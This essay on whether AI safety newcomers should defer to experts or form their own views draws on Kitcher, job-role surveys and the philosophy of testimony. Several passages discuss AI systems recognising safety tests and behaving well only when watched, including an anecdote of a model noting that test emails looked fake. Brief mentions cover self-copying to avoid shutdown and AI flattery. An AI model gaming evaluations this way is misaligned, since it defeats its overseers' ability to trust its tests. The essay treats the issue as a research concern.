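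When two policies disagree about spending, Ngo suggests giving each a share of the budget. Half the money usually achieves well over half as much, because it goes to the most important things first. This is compatible with Nanda's example, which needs increasing returns, because a funder with a large budget can pay ten people to commit to ten agendas, while Leah has only one career. Ngo also thinks that in the long term it is better to develop and apply one worldview that a person understands very well than to switch between several half-understood ones. Leah could still get this benefit if she started from someone else's worldview.

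### Why a field wants people on unlikely agendas

A field could do badly even if all its members were reasonable and each chose the agenda they thought best. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) is a philosopher's account of how scientists should divide themselves between rival approaches. It tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess at the structure and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. They haven't found the structure, because only the models would have worked.

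In one version of his mathematics, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the best chance the method could have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up. Take 100 chemists, with p at 60% for X-rays and 20% for models, and k at 0.2, so that the first five people on a method bring it 63% of the way to its best chance.

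| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 95 | 5 | 73% |
| 75 | 25 | 79.9% |
| 53 | 47 | 80.0% |

The hundredth chemist to use X-rays adds almost nothing, while the first few to build models add a lot. The best split also depends on how many chemists there are. With only five, all of them should use X-rays.

Kitcher then asks who would volunteer for the worse method. A chemist who wants only to use the method most likely to work never would, but one who wants a prize might. If everyone on the successful method has the same chance of winning, chemists will leave the crowded method until nobody gains by switching. With these numbers, they stop at a split of 75 and 25, when each has about a 0.8% chance of the prize. The group then does almost as well as it could, even though nobody has changed their mind about the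 methods.

This can fail when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose each method needs 20 people to reach its best chance of success, and the first few achieve very little. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. By Kitcher's formula, a chemist who switched to model building alone would have a chance of about 0.15%, so nobody switches. But if a laboratory director moves all 20 members of the lab to model building, each of them has a 1% chance. Kitcher concludes that a certain amount of "local autocracy" can make a scientific community more flexible. In this example, variety depends on junior chemists following their director into a method they might never have chosen themselves.

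Kitcher also gives real cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. He says the same of Joseph Priestley's work in chemistry. Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly every other chemist had given it up, and although he was wrong, he made sure the theory got every chance.

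Du Toit could have done this work without believing in drift. Kitcher considers the idea that scientists should all believe the best-supported theory while some of them pursue another. The difficulty he finds is that someone who wants only to hold true beliefs has no reason to work on a theory that is probably false. Working on it becomes reasonable when she wants her whole community to reach the truth and knows that others are working on the best-supported theory. Leah's position is similar. If nine other people have taken the other nine agendas, one of the ten people is working on the right one, and her own 90% chance of being wrong matters much less.

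A community can also have good reason to concentrate. When Kitcher compares two theories instead of two methods, dividing the scientists pays only if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the leading theory and its rival are true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. The community gains u₁ if everyone backs the true theory from the start and loses u₁ if everyone backs the false one. If the community divides and settles the question correctly, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. With p at 50%, u₁ at 100 and u₂ at 60, the left side is 30. If the theories stand at 55% and 45%, the right side is 10 and the community should divide. At 70% and 30%, the right side is 40 and it should not. u₁ is larger when the community gains more by acting at once, so people who expect AGI very soon have some reason to want fewer agendas.

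Unlike AI safety researchers, Kitcher's chemists agree on each method's chances and recognise the right answer when someone finds it. Nobody can yet check whether an agenda would make a much more capable AI safe, so a prize for the right one would be hard to award. But AI safety researchers disagree so much that some will pick unpopular agendas without a prize. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models by Kitcher and others, argues that many of the benefits of dividing the work come from differences among the people who do it. Inside views, talents, mentors and job offers are all sources of such differences, but they help less if newcomers copy one another's choices.

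### Committing without being convinced

Leah can therefore have a good reason to join an agenda without having worked out that it is the best. Nanda thinks basically every AI safety researcher with an idea for an agenda should get funding and enough staff to carry it out well, even if he personally considers the agenda worthless. Newcomers can help by picking the agenda that suits them best and deferring to the person who leads it.

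How much someone needs to agree with an organisation's research agenda depends on their role. In a comment on *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Owen Cotton-Barratt is happy for junior operations staff at an AI organisation not to believe in its research agenda at all, and for senior technical staff to think that a different agenda would be slightly better. Leah's disagreement is larger than that, since she thinks her agenda is probably wrong. But she thinks the other nine are probably wrong too, so she has no better one to leave for.

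She has to remember which of her beliefs are working assumptions. When she chooses the next experiment, she should reason as if her mentor were right. When a student asks her which agenda is most promising, or when she considers whether to leave, she should go back to giving each one 10%. It would also help to ask her mentor early on what result would make him give up the agenda.

Other people can also mistake a researcher's choice of agenda for a judgment that it is the most important one. Nanda asks researchers whether they work on something because they think it is most important or because it suits them and they enjoy it, and he thinks the two answers should lead to completely different conversations. If thirty of the forty people working on an agenda are there because they fit in well or were offered a job, a newcomer who treats all forty as votes for it overcounts its support by thirty.

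## The case for working on trust

The thirty people who joined an agenda because it suited them may still have chosen well. Someone else had already thought about why the work mattered, the agenda needed staff, and they could start straight away. Their choice is defensible, whether or not their research lead is right, if forming a reliable view of their own first would have taken more effort than it was worth.

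### What a reliable view costs

Nanda thinks that forming a view of AI risk takes at least as much work as a doctorate, and he suggests spending 10% of one's time on it. If he is right about the work involved, someone who follows this suggestion would need forty years to do what a full-time student does in four. She would spend most of her career without a reliable view of the risk, though she would learn something from the work itself.

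She could spend more time on it before choosing a career. But Nanda warns that gathering information has downsides, and that thinking harder can become a way to never decide. He also expects people who don't do research full time to find it much harder to form clear views.

Whether to think first or work first depends on how much a person learns on the job. Suppose Marta expects to have ten years in which her work could affect how AI turns out. A job she picks now has a 30% chance of being useful. If she first studies AI risk full time for two years, that chance rises to 50%, so she can expect four useful years from the remaining eight. If she starts work now, she can expect 0.6 useful years from the first two, and then she chooses again with whatever she has learned.

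| Time Marta has | Studies for two years first | Works first, learns as much | Works first, learns half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 4.0 useful years | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Five years | 1.5 useful years | 2.1 | 1.8 |

I made these numbers up, and they ignore the cost of switching jobs. But they illustrate why people who expect AGI soon should be more willing to act on trust. With only five years, Marta is better off starting work even if she learns half as much on the job as she would from studying.

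Nanda made this kind of bet himself. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he says he didn't much enjoy any of his three internships, but they convinced him that the problem was real and that he could do useful work on it. He now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

The decision to take a job is only easy to reverse if the person would notice that they ought to leave. In the same interview, Nanda says he finds it hard to keep a very different perspective from the people around him, and that it takes active effort. Someone like him who joins an organisation on trust will probably come to share its views, whether or not they are right. Before starting, they could write down what would make them leave.

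Marta may also need a less precise view than she thinks. Nanda refuses to say in public how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, partly because people would give his number too much weight, although being good at interpretability doesn't make him an expert on when AGI will arrive. He also thinks the number would make little difference to what researchers should do. He finds it plausible that AGI is near or far off, and that alignment is easy or close to impossible, so researchers should prepare for all of these possibilities. If Marta would take a safety job at any probability of catastrophe above 2%, she doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 50%. She would need a more precise estimate if her alternative were a job preventing pandemics, because the size of the risk might then decide which job to take.

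Someone who defers still has to decide whose opinion to trust. In 2022 Nanda wrote that the vast majority of the world thought AI safety was nonsense, and that this was worth taking seriously. A student who deferred to most people then would have chosen another field. Nanda also advises against devoting one's life to a strange and controversial idea without serious thought.

### What each job requires

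A research agenda needs many more people than the one who designed it. Nanda says that a few senior people at Google DeepMind deal with the rest of the company, and that many of the others improve safety by doing research that supports those senior people. How much each person has to work out for themselves depends on their job.

| Role | What she has to answer herself | What she can mostly take on trust |
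|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Which agenda to pursue, how to run its projects, and how the catastrophe she hopes to prevent would happen | How likely a catastrophe is |
| Research helper | How to run her project | Whether AI could be catastrophic, and which agenda would help |
| Engineer | How to build and test what the project needs | Whether AI could be catastrophic, and which agenda would help |
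| Operations | None of the three questions, beyond how to do her own job | All three |
| Governance researcher | How to run her project, which proposals are worth studying, and what they have to prevent | How likely a catastrophe is, and most questions outside her topic |
| Grantmaker | Whether the danger is serious, and which agendas deserve money | How to run the projects she funds |

The distinction between leads and helpers comes from Shah, who wrote in January 2021 that leads usually had a doctorate in AI or a similar subject. He associated leading with research taste and helping with research skill. People still disagree about the value of a doctorate. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* recommends one to future leads who want their own distinctive direction, but says people who want to carry out research well will learn faster as engineers on a great team. *Why you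 shouldn't do a PhD* replies that a doctorate takes three to seven years, and that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic don't have one.

People can still get AI safety work without a research agenda of their own. In Anthropic's 2026 fellowship, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor over four months. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. Choosing between pitches is a small version of choosing an agenda, but a fellow can decide based on which mentor and project suit her.

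In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations most wanted "iterators", people who quickly run experiments on established agendas. This is close to what Shah meant by a helper. But they had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they looked for people who needed little supervision. A helper now has to make more decisions about running a project than the 2021 distinction suggests.

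Engineers can defer on even more. Nanda's colleagues at DeepMind set up a small engineering team to speed up everyone else's research. He says a fast, competent engineer could have a big impact there while knowing almost nothing about research or machine learning. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) similarly says newcomers can learn many of the main ideas of alignment as they go, especially in jobs that are mostly engineering.

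For operations and other supporting work, employers seem to ask for weeks of preparation at most. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several respondents thought an introductory course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough background in AI for most jobs, though not for technical research. One such course takes 30 hours, compared with about 7,500 for a four-year doctorate. Some people who manage researchers can also rely on others' judgement of the research. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, good research managers often come from project management or executive coaching and needn't be great researchers.

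Governance researchers have more to decide. Fellows in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* choose their own topic and work on it with a supervisor. Ngo advises governance researchers to become expert on one narrow topic, such as inspecting data centres or tracking AI chips, and to leave broad strategy until later. He lists about two dozen topics that lack an expert, and thinks a beginner could add something new to one of them within six months. A newcomer could pick a topic from his list on trust, but to design an inspection, she would need to know whether the inspectors should look for a secret training run or for stolen copies of a finished model. She therefore needs her own account of at least one way things could go wrong. Banerjee's conversations with fellows suggest that many people in governance don't have such an account.

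Grantmakers have the least room to defer on agendas. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving advertised jobs on a team of three grantmakers who expected to give away more than $130 million that year. The advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, says the organisation will "rely significantly on grantmakers' inside views" about grants, and often about whole agendas. It also asks applicants for well-thought-out views on where catastrophic risk comes from and how severe it is. A grantmaker who puts $40 million into a worthless agenda wastes the time of dozens of people, while a helper who picks one wastes only her own.

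Even some grantmakers can take technical details on trust. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 advertisement for staff to work on global catastrophic risks, doesn't require technical expertise or the ability to replicate a technical paper. Each grantmaker there is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average.

### Explorers and people who carry out plans

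One proposal, from an online discussion of deference, generalizes these differences between jobs into three roles. Explorers look for insights that nobody has yet. They gain little by being right about things that others already have right, so they should pick neglected approaches and avoid converging on everyone else's beliefs. Decision-makers allocate money or labour among known options and should take better information wherever they can find it. Forecasters should produce beliefs that other people can safely adopt. The same person can move between these roles, exploring when she looks for a new technique and deciding when she hires someone to develop it.

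Someone helping to carry out a known plan should therefore defer about the plan, while someone looking for a new agenda should defer less than she would if she only wanted accurate beliefs. I find this sensible, though its author offers no evidence that groups organised this way do better. The proposal also implies that people with money to spend should be especially reluctant to depart from expert consensus, which fits badly with Coefficient Giving's advertisement. But AI safety researchers have no consensus about agendas for a grantmaker to follow, and if grantmakers funded only the most popular agendas, people looking for new ones would have no money.

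### Motivation and anxiety

Nanda says people can be great engineers, research assistants or operations workers by finding someone smart they trust, explaining their situation and doing what that person thinks is best. He thinks the main drawback is that they may not feel motivated.

Employers also care about motivation. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes small organisations that can't match the salaries at big technology companies, and so want people who care about more than pay. They look for applicants who can explain why the work matters "from their own perspective". BlueDot runs the 30-hour course, so it has an interest in saying that such a course helps. Anthropic looks for fellows who are motivated by reducing catastrophic risks. Applicants can meet both requirements without having worked out the case for AI safety on their own, just as a nurse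 can care a great deal about vaccinating children without having checked the trials.

Nanda's own history suggests that an argument may not be enough to motivate someone. He read about AI safety when he was about 14 and found the arguments reasonable, but did nothing about them for years. Talking to established researchers whose work made sense to him changed his mind about the career, and he stayed because he fell in love with interpretability. He doubts that he could keep doing a job he didn't enjoy, even if he thought it was the best thing for the world.

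He has also found a way to stay motivated while deferring on big decisions. As long as he tries hard to think for himself, he feels all right about his work, whether or not the effort makes him more accurate.

The same effort can also do harm, as it did when Nanda nearly gave up on the field. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is by a data scientist who had studied machine learning as part of her degree, had worked in AI for several years, and helped run a group of effective altruists in Finland. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. She didn't find their arguments convincing, but she liked the movement, and the conflict made her anxious.

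She avoided the question in several ways. At first she said she hadn't read enough to have an opinion. Later she decided she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk. A podcast seemed to confirm that she would need a doctorate from one particular group at a top university, which made her a bit sad but relieved. A student in her group took the same passage to mean that a motivated person didn't need a doctorate.

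Meanwhile, other people were deferring to her. One said they now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think the risk was important. She felt responsible, so she read two books on the danger and took an introductory course. She noticed that she felt relieved after each meeting, as if she had got away with something. She had been taking part as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, who used the right slang and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. When she heard a good argument, it changed only that version's views. By the end she still had no settled opinion.

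Her story supports deference in one respect. If she had felt free to say that she had no view and was going by what someone else thought, she might have avoided years of excuses, and her friends would have known not to rely on her. But besides feeling pressure to think for herself, she was afraid of insulting people who believed in the danger and of concluding that AI risk didn't matter. Fears like these may make people feel that they have to agree, even when they are allowed to defer.

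### Objections

Shlegeris worries that people who only defer never practise thinking for themselves, which experts must be able to do if others are to rely on them. People who defer may not even learn the arguments that persuade the experts. In 2015 he belonged to a student group at Stanford whose members were sceptical by default of what effective altruist organisations thought. The student groups he talked to around 2020 seemed to him less sceptical, and he suspects this was partly because the movement had come to present a more consistent view.

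A helper gets practice running projects, but she can do that for years without comparing two research agendas, and her employer may not notice that she hasn't. The people MATS Research interviewed said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

Someone who defers is also, at best, only as right as the people she trusts. That is usually good enough for a patient who trusts her doctor. But in AI safety, Ngo expects most research directions to fail, and a helper who does excellent work on one of those can't rescue it by deferring more carefully. This limit matters most to the few people trying to find a solution that nobody has found. TsviBT's advice that researchers undo their deference expressly excludes governance, recruiting and fundraising.

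People can easily overrate defiance, however. One critic of deference cited valuable organisations that had gone ahead after more experienced people advised against them. The examples included FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed in one of the largest frauds in American history.

A more practical objection is that the field may already have enough people willing to carry out someone else's plan. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, and MATS accepts only about 4–7% of its applicants. The field's main shortage is of senior researchers who can supervise them, and each additional helper who needs close supervision takes up some of those researchers' limited time.

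AI is also taking over much of what helpers do. The organisations MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years. AI systems are already better at choosing experiments than at judging research proposals. Someone who has spent years trusting her lead about the agenda may find that people now need her to judge it herself.

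She may also have to do so sooner than she planned if she unexpectedly becomes a lead. Shah thought in 2021 that moves from helper to lead were relatively uncommon, but Nanda made one almost by accident. He joined DeepMind expecting to do his own research, the team's lead stepped down a few months later, and he took over. I think this makes working on trust a better plan for a first job than for a whole career in research. Someone who wants to stay in operations or engineering has much less reason to worry.

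### Shlegeris's middle position

Shlegeris wants it to be normal for people to try to build models of whatever parts of the subject interest them, without being obliged to have a model of everything. He asks more of researchers, who should think about whether their research is valuable and try to understand the whole argument for it. Operations staff should be able to do their jobs without feeling insecure about having a worse picture of the world than people who are paid to improve theirs. He would also like people to gain status more from doing useful work than from arguing well about what others should do.

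He is just as concerned about people who aren't persuaded. If they are embarrassed to say so, nobody finds the flaws in widely held beliefs. Newcomers who examine claims carefully also notice that members can't defend their own views, and leave. He wants people to be able to say that one step of an argument confuses them without others treating this as a rebellion against the conclusion. If they change their minds about that step, nobody should expect them to know immediately what it means for the whole question.

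This would have suited the Finnish data scientist better than being told either to think for herself or to trust the experts. She could have said which claims she doubted, and her friends could have answered those without trying to convert her. Shlegeris admits he doesn't know how to create such a culture, and hiring may make it harder. An operations applicant who has to explain why the work matters from her own perspective has a reason to hide how much she takes on trust. An interviewer could ask her which parts of the argument she hasn't checked.

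## How far learning why others believe something passes on their model

A newcomer who has marked which steps in an argument he hasn't checked will usually ask the person he got them from why they believe them. Most advice on forming an inside view is about how to do this well. Nanda's first suggestion is to talk to researchers and absorb their views, trying to understand what they believe and why instead of deferring to them. When this works, he says, he has "downloaded" the other person's mental model. Whether he has depends on what he can do with the model afterwards.

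### Four things to know about a belief

Imagine a senior researcher, Ines, who thinks there is a 60% chance that the first AI system able to cause a catastrophe will pass all its developer's safety tests. Tomas has just joined her team. He could know her belief in any of these ways:

| What Tomas can do | How it looks for Ines's claim |
|---|---|
| Report her conclusion | He tells a friend that Ines says 60%. |
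| Predict her answers | A company announces that its new model passed every test. He guesses that she won't be reassured, and he is right. |
| Say what caused her belief | He can give her argument, and he knows about a test of hers that failed. |
| Reach new conclusions as she would | A company starts replaying real customers' requests as tests. Before she has heard of it, he works out that this should lower her figure a little. |

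Tomas could predict most of Ines's answers with the rule "Ines distrusts tests". The rule fails when someone asks whether developers should stop testing. Ines would say no, because weaker systems can't recognise a test, so a test can still catch them.

Tomas might also know exactly what caused her belief but be unable to apply it to a new case. He could recite her argument and have no idea what she would think of the replayed requests. By contrast, a colleague who has worked beside her for ten years might react to a suspicious test result just as she does, but be unable to say where either of them got the habit.

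An inside view is supposed to give someone a model they can use without asking the person they learned it from. Only someone who can reach new conclusions with the model has that. Even if Tomas can do this, he is still using that person's model and has to decide whether he believes it.

### Causes that aren't reasons

If Tomas asks Ines why she says 60%, she might argue that training rewards a system for behaving well when someone is checking, so a system that can tell when this is happening may learn to behave well only then. She might add that more capable systems are better at telling when someone is checking. Tomas can examine each step himself.

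She might instead tell him about the eight months she once spent building a test around an invented company's emails. The model wrote in its reasoning that the emails looked fake, and then behaved perfectly. What the model did is evidence for Tomas too, though he has it second-hand. Wasting eight months may explain why she gives the episode so much weight, but the lost time isn't itself evidence.

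Ines is also gloomy and expects most plans to fail, and nearly everyone she has eaten lunch with for five years agrees with her about tests. Knowing this would help Tomas predict her and explain why she says 60% when a cheerful researcher at another company, who knows the same facts, says 20%. But it gives him no reason to think the tests will fail, and no reason to think they will work either, since gloomy people are sometimes right.

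Her temperament and colleagues do affect how much weight he should give her opinion. Suppose Tomas starts out thinking the tests are as likely to fail as to work. He guesses that a researcher like Ines would come to expect failure 80% of the time if the tests were going to fail, and 40% if they were going to work. Her opinion then doubles the odds of failure, so he should move from 50% to 67%. Later he learns that about 90% of the people who join her team adopt its view within a few months, and he concludes that they would do so whether or not it was true. That makes the two probabilities equal, so her opinion is no longer evidence either way, and he should go back to 50%. This doesn't change the quality of her argument, which he can still judge for himself.

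People can answer the question "why are you worried about AI?" with their reasons for the belief or with other things that caused it. They often tell the story of how they entered the field, which may involve a book, a friend and a summer workshop. Someone who collected thirty such stories could learn a lot about what caused those beliefs without hearing any argument they could check.

### Asking, paraphrasing and looking for cruxes

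Nanda usually opens by asking researchers why, concretely, their research direction reduces existential risk from AI. He also asks how they most disagree with other researchers and why they aren't working on some alternative. Then he summarises what he has heard in his own words and asks what is wrong or missing.

Suppose Tomas tells Ines that he understands her view to be that AI systems will deceive their testers because they will be hostile to people. She replies that hostility has nothing to do with it, because a system trained to get high scores learns whatever gets them, including good behaviour during tests. Tomas tries again, saying that the danger arises only if the system can tell a test from real use, so developers could remove it by making tests realistic. Ines agrees that the danger depends on telling the two apart and that realistic tests would help. But she says a system that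 suspects a test everywhere could behave well for years, then act when it gets an opportunity that no tester could have faked.

Tomas got the last point only because he had put her view badly. Nanda says one advantage of paraphrasing is that correcting someone is much easier than teaching them. Paraphrasing also forces him to listen and shows him where he is confused, because confused things are awkward to say aloud. If he can't summarise a conversation on the spot, he suggests writing it up afterwards and sending it to the other person for comments. He also recommends questioning anything that might be wrong. He estimates that 90% of the time the other person is right and he learns something, and 10% of the time they had missed something.

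AI systems can now do some of the correcting. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda says that people who ask an AI to summarise a paper can't easily tell whether they have understood it. He prefers to summarise the paper himself and ask the AI what he got wrong, or to have it set him exercises. Because AI systems tend to flatter, he suggests telling them that a friend wrote the summary and wants brutal criticism. This kind of checking should work well when the paper states the whole argument. But if Ines left a step out of her paper because it seemed obvious, the AI may not notice that Tomas has left it out of his summary too.

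Ines has a similar limitation, because she can correct only what Tomas thinks to say. "Download" is therefore too strong a word for what a good paraphrase achieves, since a download also copies the parts of a file that nobody looked at. A harder check is for Tomas to work out what her view implies about a case they haven't discussed, then ask her whether he has it right.

Nanda's variation on paraphrasing is to ask about cruxes. A crux is a claim that Ines couldn't change her mind about without also changing her conclusion. She might say that her figure would fall to 20% if researchers found a reliable way to stop a system from recognising tests. She might add that companies spend too little on testing, but that her figure would hardly move if they spent ten times as much. Tomas would then know which evidence matters to her view.

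Shlegeris likes this kind of conversation because it "fails gracefully" when the other person turns out to know much more, a point he credits to Anna Salamon. Suppose Ines knows much more than Tomas. Trying to win an argument with her would embarrass him and annoy her, but if he tries to find out what her conclusion depends on, he learns more the better informed she is. Shlegeris wants people who question prestigious figures to learn exactly what those figures think and how their beliefs connect, not just what they conclude.

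### Understanding the other side without moving towards it

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration comes close to testing what these conversations can do. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together. The concerned participants were all experts, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project. They read one another's arguments, discussed them, and looked for cruxes in the form of questions whose answers would be known by 2030.

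The institute reports that each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the two sides ended about as far apart as they had begun. At the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

The cruxes didn't account for much of the gap either. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by about one percentage point, averaged over the possible outcomes. The participants had spent weeks looking for evidence that would change their minds and found very little that would arrive within seven years.

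The two groups did learn more precisely where they disagreed. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over a millennium. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things would go wrong. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

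Starting points like these are hard to pass on in conversation, because people use them to weigh every other argument. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts people's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. It traces the disagreement over existential risk mainly to premises about causes, particularly whether a complex system's behaviour comes from its design or emerges without anyone intending it. If Ines thinks AI systems are mostly emergent and Tomas thinks they are mostly designed, he can follow every step of her argument and still find its conclusion unlikely.

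The collaboration is good evidence that people can learn each other's reasons at length without adopting each other's conclusions. It is weaker evidence about whether they acquired each other's models, because the organisers measured estimates. If a sceptic had learned to reason exactly as the concerned participants did but still thought them wrong, the sceptic's estimate would not have changed. The collaboration is also a poor guide to what happens to a newcomer like Tomas, who has no settled view to defend, because it had only 22 participants and they were chosen because they disagreed.

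Adversarial collaborations sometimes change people's beliefs when the participants can run experiments. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. One had learned when a collaborator's intuition held and when their own did. These are self-reports of open-mindedness, so the 34% may be too high. But the scholars could design a study that both sides accepted, which nobody can do for a catastrophe in 2100.

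### Simulating a researcher, or taking the useful parts

Tomas can also study someone he never meets. Banerjee's conversations with fellows suggested that many of them couldn't do this. Banerjee recommends choosing a researcher with a lot of public writing and reading it carefully for perhaps five hours a week, while taking extensive notes and keeping a running list of questions. The aim is to be able to predict what the researcher would say about something new, and understand why.

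Tomas can easily test whether he has learned Ines's model. Before opening her next essay, he can write down what he expects her to conclude and what her main argument will be. If he gets the conclusion right and the argument wrong, he has probably been using a rule like "Ines distrusts tests".

Banerjee describes simulating someone as different from building an inside view, though useful alongside it. A reply under *Dangers of deference* explains how simulation can make deference safer. A person can hold several contradictory theories in mind, one for each thinker, and defer to each thinker about what their theory is but not about whether it is true. Tomas could accept Ines's account of her own view and still give that view a 30% chance of being right. The commenter finds this hard in practice because he doesn't like to adopt other people's terms until he can see that they use them consistently.

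Shlegeris contrasts learning a person's beliefs with "scrapping them for parts". In the first case, someone listening to a talk tries to learn to predict what the speaker would think about other questions. In the second, the listener takes small pieces of what the speaker says and considers whether each belongs in his own worldview. Shlegeris thinks people should do some of both. Learning a whole worldview takes a long time, so few people can do it for every speaker they hear.

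Scrapping someone's model for parts has the advantage of leaving out the causes of their beliefs that aren't reasons. If Tomas takes only Ines's point that a system may recognise its tests, it doesn't matter to him whether she is gloomy. The risk is that a part may not work without the rest of the model. Suppose Ines advises developers never to publish the details of their tests, because she expects future systems to read those details during training. If Tomas takes the advice without the reason, he may keep a test secret from the outside experts who could have told him it was broken, even when no AI system will ever train on it.

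Nanda says he formed his views by learning several people's models, comparing them, slowly merging them, deleting the parts he disagreed with and adding ideas of his own. None of the people he talked to holds the resulting model, which is probably the best evidence that he had stopped copying.

### Whether someone can simply tell you

Philosophers have argued about a general version of this problem. If a reliable person tells you something, you can usually come to know it, but it is less clear that you can come to understand it that way.

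Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that understanding why something is so takes a set of abilities that nobody can hand over by assertion. Her subject was ethics. One of her examples is a woman called Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend told her so. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but Hills thinks she doesn't yet understand why. Applied to Ines's claim, Hills's list would require Tomas to be able to do six things:

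- follow someone else's explanation of why the tests will miss a dangerous system
- give the explanation in his own words
- draw the conclusion himself when he hears the reason
- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, for example that an AI which monitors other AIs may be honest only while someone audits it
- supply the reason when he hears the conclusion
- supply the right reason for a similar conclusion

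Paraphrasing tests the second of these abilities and gives practice in the first. Tomas can do well at both and still be unable to deal with the monitoring AI, because that takes the kind of reasoning he would need to reach new conclusions the way Ines would.

Paulina Sliwa disagrees, arguing in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015) that understanding why something is so is a matter of knowing why it is so. People can pass on knowledge by telling, so they can pass on understanding too. On her view, someone who can handle many related cases simply has more knowledge than someone who can't. In *Testifying Understanding* (2017), Kenneth Boyd argues more narrowly that testimony can provide understanding at least when the understanding is easy.

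Boyd's position fits ordinary experience well. If a guard announces that a train is late because a tree has fallen on the line, the passengers understand at once. They can work out that a bus might be quicker and that other trains on the line will be late. They can do this because they already had a good model of trains and trees, and the guard supplied only the one fact they lacked.

How much Tomas learns from a sentence of Ines's therefore depends on his background. An engineer who has trained language models for years may hear "the model will recognise the test" and see most of the implications. An economics graduate may need months before he can see as many. Hills and Sliwa would describe those months differently, but they would agree that the graduate needs more than the sentence.

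### What the laser builders couldn't write down

Some of what an expert knows is never put into words. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists trying to copy a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and several British laboratories wanted one.

Collins found that nobody built a working laser using only written sources or the help of a go-between who hadn't built one. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built one, usually over a long period with visits and telephone calls, and some people who had this contact still failed.

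Secrecy explains part of this, since the laboratories were competitors. But experts also left out details they didn't know mattered. For example, one wire in the electrical circuit had to be short. Early builders who copied the layout of a working laser got a short wire without knowing they needed one, while someone working from the circuit diagram could easily make it too long.

Collins later described a similar case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). A Russian group had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once started. Western groups failed to match the result for about twenty years, and succeeded only after Russian and British scientists had spent time in each other's laboratories. The work depended on details such as how to grease the thread that held the crystal, which one of the Russians sometimes did by running the thread across his nose.

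If even physicists with a circuit diagram need to visit, a newcomer to AI safety should not expect to acquire a researcher's judgement from essays. But the laser builders could tell which visits had succeeded, because their lasers either worked or didn't. A visitor who can't tell which habits matter will pick up useless ones too. If Tomas spends a year with Ines, he may absorb her pessimism along with her ability to spot a suspicious result, and he will have no experiment he can run to find out which of the two makes her right about tests.

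### Mentoring as many corrected judgements

Nanda writes that a mentor passes on this kind of knowledge by advising a researcher on decisions. She lends him her conceptual frameworks this way, and he slowly absorbs them by "supervised learning". In machine learning, that means training a system on many examples that each have the right answer attached, without anyone having to write down the rule that connects the examples with the answers.

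Nanda took this further in 2025, in the section of *My Research Process* on research taste. He compares taste to a network that learns from data. A researcher finds out within hours whether a guess about a bug was right, so this judgement improves quickly. Finding out whether a project was a good choice can take months or years, and luck affects the answer. A mentor can supply answers much sooner. Nanda recommends predicting what the mentor will say before asking, then looking into any difference.

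Tomas could get feedback much faster from Ines than from his own projects. Suppose he finishes two projects a year, which gives him ten results after five years. If he brings Ines five decisions each week and she corrects them, he will have about 250 corrections after one year. He can also ask her about projects that nobody will ever carry out.

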